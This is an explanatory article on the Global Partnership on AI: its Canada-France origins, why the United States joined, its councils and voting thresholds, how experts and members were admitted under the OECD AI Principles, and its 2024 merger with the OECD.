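# The founding Terms of Reference and original governance of the Global Partnership on AI

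## What was the Global Partnership on AI, and where did its design come from?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") was an international initiative in which governments and outside experts worked together on the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. It had a council of member governments, a Steering Committee of officials and experts, and a larger body of experts who carried out projects. Its founding document, the Terms of Reference, set out how these bodies worked. In July 2024 the head of the OECD, which housed GPAI's secretariat, announced that GPAI was merging with the OECD's own work on AI policy. By then membership had grown to 29, according to *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank.

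Two older organisations shaped GPAI. One was the Group of Seven (G7), an informal club of rich democracies made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The G7 has no permanent staff. Each year one country holds the presidency, hosts the leaders' summit and largely sets the agenda. Canada held the presidency in 2018, France in 2019 and the United States in 2020.

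The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. In 2020 it had 37 member countries and a large permanent staff that gathered data and drafted policy standards. In May 2019 its governing Council adopted a Recommendation on AI, whose core is the OECD AI Principles. Five of these are values for anyone who builds or runs AI systems: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The other five advise governments on research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but a country that adheres to it makes a political commitment. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere. All 37 members and seven other countries had done so by GPAI's first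 meeting, according to the OECD blog post *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*. Brookings traces the Principles back to G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017, beginning with a ministers' meeting in Takamatsu, Japan. The G20, a wider group of large economies, based the AI principles it endorsed at Osaka in June 2019 on the OECD's.

### The proposal for an International Panel on AI

GPAI began as a Canadian and French plan for a panel of experts. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced the plan on 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit in Canada. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) called for an "international study group" of government experts and recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. The group had to "be able to work independently", with only a small permanent structure to support it.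 A task force was to recommend the group's scope and governance by the end of the year.

In December 2018 the study group became the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would produce analysis to "guide AI policy development" and help countries adopt AI responsibly. It would write reports and assessments at its members' request and follow the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations to find gaps. Its proposed topics ranged from scientific advances and economic change to human rights, geopolitics and cultural diversity.

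Brookings reports that GPAI was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body in which scientists assess published climate research for governments. GPAI's official FAQ (2021) described its task as assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", including "options for adaptation and mitigation". Both phrases come almost unchanged from the principles that govern the IPCC's work, and "adaptation" and "mitigation" are standard terms in climate policy.

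On 16 May 2019 in Paris, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers, Canada's innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, and France's secretary of state for digital affairs, Cédric O, released a draft Declaration for the panel. It set out ten shared values, including human rights, democratic institutions, transparency, sustainable development and the bridging of digital divides. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The United States was the only G7 country missing. The ministers expected to launch the panel that August at the G7 summit in Biarritz.

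### What GPAI kept from the panel

The French government's draft organisation sheet for the panel, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the same bodies that Bains and O announced in May 2019. GPAI's *General Introduction*, a slide presentation from November 2020, includes an organisation chart of GPAI's bodies, and the official 2021 FAQ adds their composition.

| | The panel (draft) | GPAI (2020–2021) |
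|---|---|---|
| Political direction | Annual high-level meeting | GPAI Council of ministers or deputy ministers |
| Mixed committee | Steering Committee of states, industry, scientists and civil society | Steering Committee of government and non-government representatives |
| Expert body | Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary, with a yearly meeting and report | Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary, with at least one meeting a year |
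| Working groups | Examples only: governance, innovation, development | Responsible AI; data governance; future of work; innovation and commercialisation |
| Administration | One secretariat, with no host specified | Secretariat at the OECD, plus Centres of Expertise in Montréal and Paris |
| Common values | The panel's own Declaration | The OECD AI Principles |

The Global Partnership on AI kept the basic structure that Canada and France had settled about a year before the launch, when the United States had not yet joined. Both versions had politicians at the top, a mixed committee in the middle and experts below, and both used the same cumbersome name for the experts' plenary.

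Some of the differences between the draft and GPAI matter more than the resemblance. The draft had no Centres of Expertise and no role for the OECD. It also said that participating countries would "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions" of the panel. GPAI kept the experts' plenary, but neither the founders' joint statement of June 2020 nor the revised *Terms of Reference* (2022) contains a similar commitment. Under the 2022 text, ministers welcome and discuss the experts' annual report, and may issue recommendations based on the experts' work when they think it appropriate.

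### Why the United States stayed out, and why it joined

Canada and France formally put the proposal to the G7 at Biarritz in August 2019. According to Brookings, every member except the United States supported it.

American officials worried about regulation and about duplicating the OECD's work. President Donald Trump's administration argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, the Associated Press reported in *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, carried by Daily Excelsior. Omaar wrote in *U.S. Global Leadership on AI a Welcome Development*, a comment for the Center for Data Innovation, that Washington feared its European allies would use the forum to push for aggressive rules without clear evidence of harm. The United States also held back in part because it thought the new group would conflict with the OECD's framework, according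 to Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020). The two worries were related, because the United States had already endorsed the OECD AI Principles and the new group had its own list of values and a mandate to guide policy.

The reversal came in the last week of May 2020, and the public reason was China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations, and that democracies needed shared principles to counter this. Speaking to Bloomberg, he compared GPAI to a US-backed effort in 2019, in which 32 countries agreed on 5G security standards that were widely seen as aimed at Huawei and ZTE. *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece reposted by the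 White House, opened its case for GPAI with China's reported use of colour-coded health scores during the pandemic to decide who could leave home.

The United States wanted a group of democracies because of China, but that does not explain why it accepted GPAI after refusing it for a year. Kratsios attributed the change to negotiations over the preceding year and to changes in the group's scope. He said American negotiators had worked hard to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

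Brookings credits the United States with three further changes, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **The name.** "Panel" became "Partnership", Brookings reports, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. No second account confirms the motive. The timing is also unclear. In its press release on the launch, OECD (2020) used the name GPAI for the proposal made at Biarritz, nine months before the United States joined, though the release's writers may simply have applied the new name to an older event.
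- **The host.** Brookings' claim is only that the United States supported putting GPAI at the OECD. Macron had announced an OECD secretariat in October 2019, at a forum in Paris, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a launch notice on the site of the French chamber of commerce there. The choice was therefore public while the United States was still refusing to join. American pressure in the negotiations may have contributed to it, but it was not a condition that Washington extracted at the end.
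- **The foundation.** The claim that the United States suggested building GPAI on the OECD AI Principles has the best support. It answers the objection that Bloomberg reported, and the documents show the switch: in May 2019 the panel had a ten-point Declaration of its own, and in June 2020 GPAI's founders cited the OECD Recommendation instead.

Brookings is unreliable on the chronology, since it dates Canada's G7 presidency to 2017 and France's to 2018, each a year too early. The G7 science and technology ministers gave the correct years, 2018 and 2019, when they agreed on 28 May 2020 to launch GPAI (G7, 2020). Its initial focus was to include the response to COVID-19. Some newspapers treated the agreement as the launch itself.

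### The launch and the mandate

The formal launch followed on 15 June 2020 with GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The fifteen founders were the European Union, the seven G7 countries, and Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. According to the statement's footnotes, the European Union had not yet completed its formal accession, and the arrangement for a secretariat at the OECD was "in its final stages".

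The founders committed to support AI that respects human rights, basic freedoms and "shared democratic values", and referred to the OECD Recommendation for what these meant. GPAI's own, narrower job was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" by supporting research and applied activities. It would do this through four working groups and, in the short term, a study of how AI could help with the pandemic. The founders did not list the panel's earlier task of guiding AI policy development.

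The 2022 Terms of Reference define the limits of the mandate much more sharply. Under them, GPAI carries out applied projects and concentrates on applying AI and putting the Principles into practice "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". It does not work on national defence, and membership creates no legally binding rights or obligations in domestic or international law.

The evidence that these points already held in 2020 is stronger for some than for others. The focus on applied work is certain, since it is in the joint statement, and the November 2020 presentation described GPAI as "project-oriented". Kratsios's remark of May 2020 is good support for the exclusion of norm-setting, though he was describing what one government had negotiated for, not quoting a rule. There is no confirmation of the exclusion of defence before 2022, and neither the joint statement nor the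 2021 FAQ mentions the subject. The same is true of the clause on legal status, although the form of the launch is some evidence for it. The founders issued a one-page political statement with no articles, ratification or sanctions, which is not how states normally create legal duties for themselves.

Brookings reports that many experts joined GPAI expecting to make policy recommendations, while the American government and some large European ones insisted from the outset that policy belonged to bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission. GPAI's own wording was ambiguous. The November 2020 presentation invited experts to help "shape the global agenda on the responsible adoption of AI", which a newcomer could easily take to mean policy. Even the 2022 text allows working groups to make practical recommendations on how to apply AI in line with the Principles.

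### The documents and their dates

The joint statement of June 2020 identifies GPAI's founders, purpose and supporting bodies, but it has no voting rules or procedure for admitting members. Those belonged in the 2020 Terms of Reference, which GPAI posted on its website. GPAI summarized its structure and procedures in the November 2021 version of its FAQ, while the earlier Terms of Reference were in use. The FAQ directs applicants to Annex A, which reprints the OECD AI Principles, so the annex predates the 2022 revision of the Terms.

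The GPAI Council approved the revised Terms of Reference in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. The revision changed GPAI's arrangements as well as the wording. For example, the Steering Committee had five government representatives and six other members in 2021, but the revised text gave each group six seats. A rule in the FAQ was in force a year before the revision, but may not date from the launch. A rule that appears only in the 2022 text may date from the launch or may have been added in the revision.

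## Who decided what, and by what majority?

Governments had the final say in GPAI from its launch until its merger with the OECD's work. The changes were in how much ordinary business went through the Steering Committee, where outside experts had seats, and how much went through meetings of governments alone. The main evidence for the earlier arrangement is GPAI's FAQ of November 2021.

### The GPAI Council

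Every member had a seat on the GPAI Council. In 2020 and 2021 the Council was a single body of ministers or deputy ministers that made the final decision on everything, including who could join. Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron opened its first meeting on 4 December 2020, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. UNESCO and the OECD could take part in the discussion as observers.

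The 2022 revision kept the same members but split their meetings into two formats. Ministers or their deputies met once a year as the Ministerial Council. Officials from every member met three times a year as the Executive Council, and the lead chair could call extra meetings. The Ministerial Council admitted members, approved the themes for the experts' work and could issue public statements or recommendations. The Executive Council appointed experts, opened and closed working groups, and approved projects and the budget.

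Under GPAI's 2022 text, three countries shared the chair as lead, outgoing and incoming chairs. Each year the Council elected a new incoming chair by simple majority. That country led the Council the next year and supported its successor the year after. The lead chair ran the meetings, normally hosted the annual summit and had a leading role in speaking for the members. The incoming chair drafted the themes for the following year, so each country had a large say in the agenda for its own year as lead chair.

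At least part of this rotation dates from 2020. At the December summit, Canada held the chair and France was the incoming chair, due to take over for 2022, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI. Japan followed France. In the 2022 election, the members chose India as incoming chair, and by July 2024 India held the chair, with Japan outgoing and Serbia incoming, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau in *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024). The pattern has changed since the merger, and Singapore and South Korea co-chaired the Council's February 2026 meeting, according to GPAI (2026).

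### Two thirds of the votes

Before the revision, the Council admitted new members by a two-thirds majority, which is its only voting rule known from that period. In 2022 a two-thirds majority was the general rule, including for changes to the Terms of Reference. Electing the incoming chair was one of the few exceptions. The table gives the number of votes needed if every member voted.

| Body | Votes in total | Needed for two thirds | Enough to block |
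|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI Council, founding members | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| GPAI Council, November 2022 | 29 | 20 | 10 |
| Steering Committee, 2020–2021 (if the rule applied) | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Steering Committee, 2022 text | 12 | 8 | 5 |

The European Union is counted among the 15 founders, but it may have had no vote in 2020. Its governments agreed only on 15 February 2021 that the European Commission should sign the letter of intent to join, according to the Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2021). Without the EU, the threshold would still have been 10 votes, because two thirds of 14 rounds up to 10, but five members could have blocked a decision instead of six.

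As membership grew from 15 to 29, the G7 countries lost the ability to block decisions that needed a two-thirds majority, while the EU and its member states gained it. Among the 15 founders, the G7 countries had seven votes, one more than they needed to block a decision. Among 29 members, they had eight votes even with the EU's included, two too few. The EU and its member states had five of the 15 founding votes, one too few. By November 2022, twelve EU countries were members, according to the list in *GPAI（Global Partnership on AI）関連調査最終報告書* (2023), a survey for Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. With the EU's own vote, they had 13, enough to block. These comparisons are based only on vote counts, and there is no evidence that either group voted as a bloc.

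Under the 2022 text, the Council voted only if a member objected to a proposal. It could also decide in writing, in which case a proposal passed if no member objected within two weeks, or within a shorter period if the lead chair thought one justified. The text does not specify whether the two-thirds majority was of all members or of those voting, which would have mattered in a vote with many abstentions.

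Both levels of the Council handled the 2024 decision on GPAI's future. A special working group, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May, according to GPAI (2024). In June the Executive Council approved a text and sent it to the Ministerial Council for a decision in writing. When ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July, the Press Information Bureau announced a consensus.

### The origin of the Executive Council

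The Executive Council almost certainly began with the November 2022 revision, the earliest known document that names it. *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* (WBC-RTI.info, 2020), a news item from the day after GPAI's launch, lists three bodies above the working groups: a ruling council that included ministers, a steering committee and an experts' plenary. The organisation chart in GPAI's November 2020 presentation and the November 2021 FAQ list the same three.

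The numbering of the ministers' meetings also suggests that members regarded the Ministerial Council as the original Council under a longer name, and the Executive Council as the addition. The New Delhi meeting of July 2024 was officially the Ministerial Council's sixth. A body created in November 2022 and normally meeting once a year is unlikely to have met six times by then, so the count probably goes back to December 2020. Officials may well have met informally before 2022 to prepare for their ministers, but no known rule gave such meetings any powers.

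Many of the new body's powers had belonged to the Steering Committee. The table compares the 2021 arrangement with the 2022 text.

| Task | Before the revision | Under the 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing countries that applied to join | Steering Committee, which advised the Council | Executive Council, which advised the Ministerial Council; the committee could give its views |
| Setting up working groups | Steering Committee | Executive Council, on the committee's proposal |
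| Annual work plan | Steering Committee developed it | Steering Committee developed it; Executive Council approved it |
| Choosing experts who put themselves forward | Steering Committee selected; Council approved | Steering Committee recommended; Executive Council appointed |
| Guiding the Secretariat and the Centres of Expertise | Steering Committee | Executive Council |

The evidence for the last row is weaker than for the others because the 2021 FAQ does not cover the point. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, an undated reference entry, describes a committee with the older mix of five government and six non-government seats as guiding the Secretariat. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, also assigned this task to the Steering Committee in its FAQ for a later GPAI summit, although the 2022 text had already given it to the Executive Council. The FAQ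 uses the older name "Centres of Expertise", so IndiaAI probably copied an earlier account of the committee and updated only the name of the body above it.

It is not known who, if anyone, previously held some of the Executive Council's other powers, such as approving the budget and setting a communications policy. The original Council may have exercised them itself.

The transfer reduced the experts' formal influence. They had six of the 11 seats on the committee that set up working groups in 2021, but none on the Executive Council, which could invite them only as observers. The loss was smaller than it appears from the table, because the old committee was already carrying out the Council's directions and ministers could presumably have overruled it. After 2022 officials could do this at any of their three yearly meetings, without waiting for a minister.

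### The Steering Committee

The first Steering Committee took office at the December 2020 summit. Its five government members were Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United States, according to ActuIA. All five belonged to the G7, although India and Mexico were founding members of GPAI and the partnership had promised to take particular account of emerging and developing countries.

Non-government members held six seats. Joanna Shields, chief executive of the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI, held one as chair of the Experts Group. Ashley Llorens held the seat for science, Francesca Rossi for industry, Carly Kind for civil society and Christina Colclough for labour. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society of AI researchers, held the seat for an international organisation.

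Shields was also co-chair of the committee, according to her profile on GPAI's website, *Baroness Joanna Shields*. The 2022 text states the same arrangement in general terms, with the lead chair of the Council and the chair of the Experts Group running the committee together. Under that text, the committee met twice a year unless it decided otherwise. It could also hold larger meetings open to all members and the heads of the working groups, but could not make decisions there.

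After the revision added a sixth government seat, three of the six seats belonged to the Council's chairs. The Executive Council filled the other three, one with an emerging or developing country. In the 2022 election, Canada and the United States won the extra government seats, joining the three chairs, Japan, France and India. Four of these five countries were again G7 members, so reserving a seat for an emerging or developing country was a real change.

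The committee's government members had to gather and represent the views of all GPAI members, not only their own. Its expert members had to do the same for all GPAI experts.

Under the 2022 text the committee, like the Council, voted only if someone objected, and a proposal then needed a two-thirds majority. If everyone voted, that meant eight of the 12 votes. The governments and the experts had six votes each, so neither group could pass a proposal without at least two votes from the other. Either group could block a proposal even if one of its own members supported it.

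There is no confirmation that the committee used the two-thirds rule in 2020. GPAI's FAQ gives the committee's composition and tasks but not the majority it needed for decisions, and the Council's two-thirds rule does not prove that the committee had one. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal would have needed eight of the 11 votes. The five governments would have needed three experts, the six experts would have needed two governments, and either side could have blocked a proposal. The sixth government seat would then only have cut the number of experts the governments needed from three to two. Under a simple majority rule, the six experts could have outvoted all five governments until the sixth government seat ended their majority.

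Even after 2022, empty seats could have let the governments carry a decision alone. A seat with no nominee stayed vacant, and the text set no minimum attendance. If three of the experts' seats had been empty, the governments' six votes would have been two thirds of the remaining nine, enough to carry a decision if the rule counted only filled seats.

The revision also changed the committee's stated purpose. In 2021 its role, according to the FAQ, was to implement "the direction provided by the GPAI Council". In 2022 it was a forum for co-ordination and exchange between members and experts. It kept the power to draw up the work plan, assign experts to working groups and recommend whom to appoint.

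### The Experts Group and the appointment of experts

All of GPAI's experts belonged to the Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary, or Experts Group. In 2021 it had 100 to 150 members from science, industry, civil society, trade unions, international organisations and governments. They served as individuals for three years, without pay, and according to the FAQ, the work took six to eight hours a month. The whole group met at the annual summit.

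The group elected its chair each year by a majority of the experts. The 2022 text allowed two re-elections and restricted the post to experts from science, industry, civil society, labour and international organisations, so an expert who worked for a government could join the group but not chair it.

Member governments could nominate experts, or people could put themselves forward. GPAI did not take its first 15 self-nominated experts until 2021, after a competition run by the Centres of Expertise. Governments must therefore have nominated most of the others, roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the group, although the experts did not represent their countries.

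The 2022 rules weakened this dependence. Each member could nominate up to three experts, and the total number of experts could not exceed six times the number of members. With 29 members, the cap was 174 experts, of whom at most 87 could be government nominees, so at least half of a full group had to be self-nominated. The Executive Council and the Steering Committee also had to seek a balance between government nominees and self-nominated experts, between sectors, and across nationalities and gender. Experts did not have to be nationals of a GPAI member.

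The cap may have been new. GPAI had 19 members after its first summit, so the same formula would have allowed 114 experts, which is below most of the range the FAQ gives for 2021.

Governments still decided on every appointment. The Steering Committee recommended candidates and the Executive Council appointed them. If a member objected, the appointment needed a two-thirds majority, so ten of the 29 governments could block a candidate. The Executive Council could also end an expert's participation for a conflict of interest or for acting against GPAI's shared values.

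### The path of a project

One example of how these powers worked together is a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for analysing data without exposing the personal or confidential information in it. According to METI, GPAI's working group on data governance had begun such a project by 2022 and planned to expand it in 2023. Under GPAI's 2022 text, a project of this kind went through four stages.

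1. **Theme.** The Experts Group proposed themes for the following year. The incoming chair of the Council used these to draft a proposal, the Executive Council settled the final version, and the Ministerial Council approved it.
2. **Work plan.** The working group proposed the project to the Steering Committee. The committee put it into an annual work plan, after consulting the working group about any changes, and the Executive Council approved the plan. A project that the Executive Council left out did not go ahead.
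3. **Research.** The working group chose at least three of its experts as project leads. They could bring in outsiders if all the leads agreed. The group also had to send drafts or progress reports to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment.
4. **Publication.** All the project leads had to approve the result, which had to carry the names of the experts who had approved it. The Experts Group reviewed it before it went to the Council.

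The experts made the final decisions at the fourth stage. Working groups normally decided by a two-thirds majority, but a single project lead could stop a report. Governments could comment on a draft, but no rule required their approval of its contents. The working group's experts were solely responsible for the finished work, which had to carry a disclaimer stating whose views it expressed.

Governments had the stronger position at every earlier stage, and one of their powers did not require a majority. Before a project could receive significant outside funding or other support through an Expert Support Centre, the Centre had to notify the Executive Council and the Steering Committee. An objection from any one member stopped the collaboration, so a single government could block an outside partner's support for a project, although it could not use this power to change the text of a report.

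The Executive Council also wrote the communications policy for everything GPAI published, "taking into account reputational risk". This policy could affect how prominently a report appeared. The Council could also refuse to continue a project in the next work plan or decline to reappoint its experts.

The experts could write freely in their own report of November 2022, which was written before the revised rules took effect. They advised governments, according to METI's summary, to weigh the merits of formal AI regulation against those of industry guidelines, even though GPAI was supposed to leave policy to other bodies. Their top request to the Council and the Steering Committee, however, was for closer relations with governments. They wanted members to join the groups steering individual projects, help put the results into practice and consider which projects to adopt themselves.

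## Who could join, and what did the tie to the OECD AI Principles require?

Any country could apply to join GPAI, whether or not it belonged to the OECD. An applicant had to endorse the OECD AI Principles, show that it actively promoted responsible AI, and win the votes of two thirds of the members. The European Union was the only member that was not a country.

The criteria for judging applicants very probably date from the 2020 Terms of Reference. GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021), a guide to assessing applications, reproduces them from the Terms in force in April 2021, ten months after the launch, and there is no sign that the Terms were revised in between. The same passage mentions Annex A, so the annex is probably original too.

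### The application

Under the procedure that GPAI published in November 2021, an application had four stages:

1. **Letter of intent.** The country wrote to the Secretariat with its reasons for joining. A minister-level official or an ambassador had to sign the letter.
2. **Endorsement of the values.** The country confirmed that it shared the values in the OECD Recommendation. If it had not adhered to the Recommendation, it could endorse the principles in Annex A instead.
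3. **Assessment.** The Steering Committee judged the application and made a recommendation to the GPAI Council.
4. **Decision.** The Council voted, and admission needed a two-thirds majority.

The committee assessed applicants on three criteria: their commitment to responsible AI and the shared values; how active they were in advancing responsible AI, "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad; and the level of expertise among AI experts working in their region. Because the last criterion covered the region and not only the country, a small state could benefit from its neighbours' universities and companies.

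The GPAI revision of November 2022 moved the assessment to the Executive Council. It kept the three criteria but added that assessors should allow for differences between regions and aim for a geographically diverse group of experts. The Executive Council also had to seek out possible members from under-represented regions, and a rejected country could apply again.

A GPAI web page inviting applications by 1 June 2023 still named the Steering Committee as the assessor. It was probably out of date, since IndiaAI and the revised Terms both named the Executive Council. No new members joined in that round.

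### The principles in Annex A

Annex A reprints, word for word, the ten principles that the OECD adopted in 2019.

| Principle | Addressed to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Everyone involved in AI | Use AI to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Everyone involved in AI | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; build in safeguards such as a role for human decisions |
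| Transparency and explainability | Everyone involved in AI | Let people know when they are dealing with AI, and let those it harms challenge the outcome |
| Robustness, security and safety | Everyone involved in AI | Keep systems safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse; keep data and decisions traceable; manage risks throughout |
| Accountability | Everyone involved in AI | Answer for the proper working of AI systems |
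| Research and development | Governments | Consider long-term public funding and open datasets |
| Digital ecosystem | Governments | Develop infrastructure and safe, fair ways to share data |
| Policy environment | Governments | Consider testing AI in controlled settings; review existing rules |
| Skills and jobs | Governments | Train people and support workers who lose their jobs |
| International co-operation | Governments | Share knowledge; promote global technical standards and comparable statistics |

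Endorsing this list committed a government to little. The principles contain no bans or deadlines, and several only recommend that governments "consider" a policy. The principle that mentions democratic values is about how "AI actors" behave, meaning the organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate AI systems. A government can be an AI actor, but the principle does not require a country to be a democracy.

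### Why some countries needed the annex

Countries that adhere to an OECD Recommendation make a political commitment to its principles, and the OECD expects them to "do their best to implement them" (*Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Through Annex A, a country outside the OECD could accept the same ten principles as a condition of joining GPAI without adhering to the Recommendation itself.

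At least one founding member probably needed this option. AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the countries that signed up to the Principles in May 2019 as the OECD's 36 members at the time and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. India and Singapore were not among them. Singapore had adhered by December 2023, when there were eight adherents outside the OECD's membership (OECD, 2024). India, Senegal and Serbia were not among the eight, although all three belonged to GPAI, so they must have relied on Annex A unless GPAI made an exception for them. If adherence had been compulsory, GPAI might not have included India, its chair in 2024, or Senegal, its only African member.

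Annex A was a fixed copy of the OECD Principles, so later revisions to the Principles did not change it. In May 2024 the OECD revised the Principles to cover misinformation, the ability to override or shut down harmful AI systems, and environmental sustainability. Countries that had endorsed only Annex A had not accepted these additions. This difference had little time to have any effect, because the merger followed two months later.

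### How much was left to members' judgement

GPAI gave applicants a questionnaire, GPAI's *Frame for the Letter of intent*, to help them write their letters. Applicants had up to 500 words to explain why they wanted to join and another 500 to describe their work on responsible AI. They also had to name and briefly describe their laws or policies in four areas:

- digital surveillance, restrictions on online content and access to public services
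- privacy and the movement of data across borders
- open government
- digital security

Answers were limited to 150 words for each area, which is very little space to describe a country's surveillance law. Other questions covered five years of public spending on AI research, and the number of AI patents and advanced degrees.

All of this was self-reported, so on 16 March 2021 the Steering Committee also approved a list of 11 "reference metrics" from outside sources. Three covered responsible AI, including an index of how governments use AI for surveillance. Three more measured technical strength, including Stanford University's AI Index. The other five covered broader conditions in a country: inequality, open data, and ratings of freedom or democracy by Freedom House, V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit.

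Democracy was more prominent in the assessment than in the Principles. Annex A mentions democratic values only once, saying that AI actors should respect them, while three of the 11 metrics rated a country's whole political system.

Even so, members had almost complete discretion over the decision. The 2021 guide set no minimum score, no weights and no rule for conflicting ratings. The criteria were matters of degree, such as how active a country was. Members could admit a country with poor ratings or turn down one with good ratings, and no known rule required them to give reasons.

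### The European Union and the first enlargement

The European Union was a founding member of GPAI in name before it had finished joining, so founder status was political and did not depend on completed paperwork. According to the Council of the European Union's *Signature of the Letter of Intent* (2021), the EU's member governments were asked on 11 February 2021 whether they agreed that the European Commission should sign the letter of intent, and they had until noon on 15 February to answer. The Council announced that day, eight months after GPAI's launch, that all of them had agreed.

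The first enlargement was also less formal than the later procedure. In November 2020 GPAI was preparing a "next wave of members, including emerging and developing countries". India Education Diary reported that Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain were due to join after the Council's first meeting on 4 December. Only Brazil was an emerging or developing country. All four had signed up to the OECD Principles in 2019, so none needed Annex A.

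The Steering Committee did not approve GPAI's metrics until three months later. The committee took office only at the December summit, so it is unclear who assessed the four applications. The founders may have agreed to accept them.

### UNESCO as an observer

Apart from the EU, international organisations could not become members, but they could be observers. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, became an observer on both the Council and the Steering Committee. India Education Diary reported that the OECD was the only other international institution with this status. At the December 2020 meeting, Gabriela Ramos, a senior UNESCO official, offered to help GPAI recruit African members and asked members to co-ordinate with UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of AI, which was then in preparation.

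Under the 2022 GPAI text, observers had to commit to the same values as members. They could speak at the chair's invitation but could not take part in decisions. An international organisation could have observer status for a year at a time or for a single meeting, and the Executive Council could withdraw that status by a two-thirds majority. The bodies open to year-long observers did not include the Steering Committee, so UNESCO may have lost its regular place there.

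### Removing a member

The 2022 Terms of Reference had a procedure for expelling a member that no longer acted in line with the shared values:

1. The Executive Council or the Steering Committee opened a review by simple majority.
2. The member received written notice and could submit information for a written report.
3. The Ministerial Council considered the report. If two thirds agreed that the member had not met its commitments, its membership ended.

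Opening a review of a member was much easier than expelling it. On a full Steering Committee of 12, the six experts could open a review with the support of only one government. Expulsion needed 20 votes if all 29 governments voted. No rule stopped the accused member from voting, so it could have blocked its expulsion with its own vote and nine others. An expelled member could apply again and explain what it had done to address the concerns.

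There is no confirmation that the 2020 text had this procedure. The April 2021 guide and the November 2021 FAQ cover only admission, although the FAQ gave the Council the final say on "membership and participation", which could have included expulsion. GPAI does not appear to have expelled anyone. Membership stayed at 29 from the 2022 revision to the merger, and the enlarged partnership kept all the earlier members. A review that ended without an expulsion might never have become public.

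### Like-mindedness and China

The 2022 text described GPAI as "grounded in the political will, and like-mindedness, of its Members". Outlook India reported that members at the December 2023 summit intended to expand GPAI to other "like-minded" countries, and noted that China was not a member.

No known rule excluded China. It belongs to the G20, which in 2019 endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, so Annex A would probably not have been a serious obstacle. The assessment, which included questions about surveillance and democracy ratings, would have been harder to pass. China would then have needed votes from member governments, including the United States, which had publicly said it joined GPAI to counter Chinese influence. There is no sign that China ever applied.

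The objection to such a test is that it weakened GPAI as a source of evidence. GPAI was supposed to assess information about AI's effects on a "comprehensive" basis, wording borrowed from the climate panel, which includes China. But GPAI did not include China's government, even though China develops some of the world's leading AI systems. Under the 2022 text, Chinese researchers could in theory have taken part as individual experts, but no member government could have helped them apply their results in China.

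One argument for the test is that GPAI was mainly a place for joint projects, which are easier among governments that already agree on what responsible use means. Sharing principles also meant that members could start work without a long negotiation over values. Countries that wanted a forum open to almost everyone already had the United Nations. These are good reasons for a club that runs applied projects to be selective, but weaker ones for a body that also set out to be a global reference point on AI.

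China has since helped create an alternative. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Ten of the signatories were African, while GPAI had only one African member six years after its launch. Brazil and Serbia also signed, although both belong to GPAI and Serbia had co-chaired it in 2025, so they evidently did not see membership of a like-minded group as a reason to stay out of a Chinese-led one.

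### Membership since the merger

The merger brought in every OECD country that had not already joined, without separate applications, and raised membership from 28 to 44 countries, plus the EU. All 16 new members were OECD countries, although the declaration announcing the merger promised a "particular focus on low and middle-income countries" (GPAI, 2024).

To join, a country must now adhere to the OECD Recommendation, as endorsing Annex A is no longer enough. It must also play an active role in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, and pay annual dues, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an applicant, whereas before the merger it took ten of the 29 members to do so.

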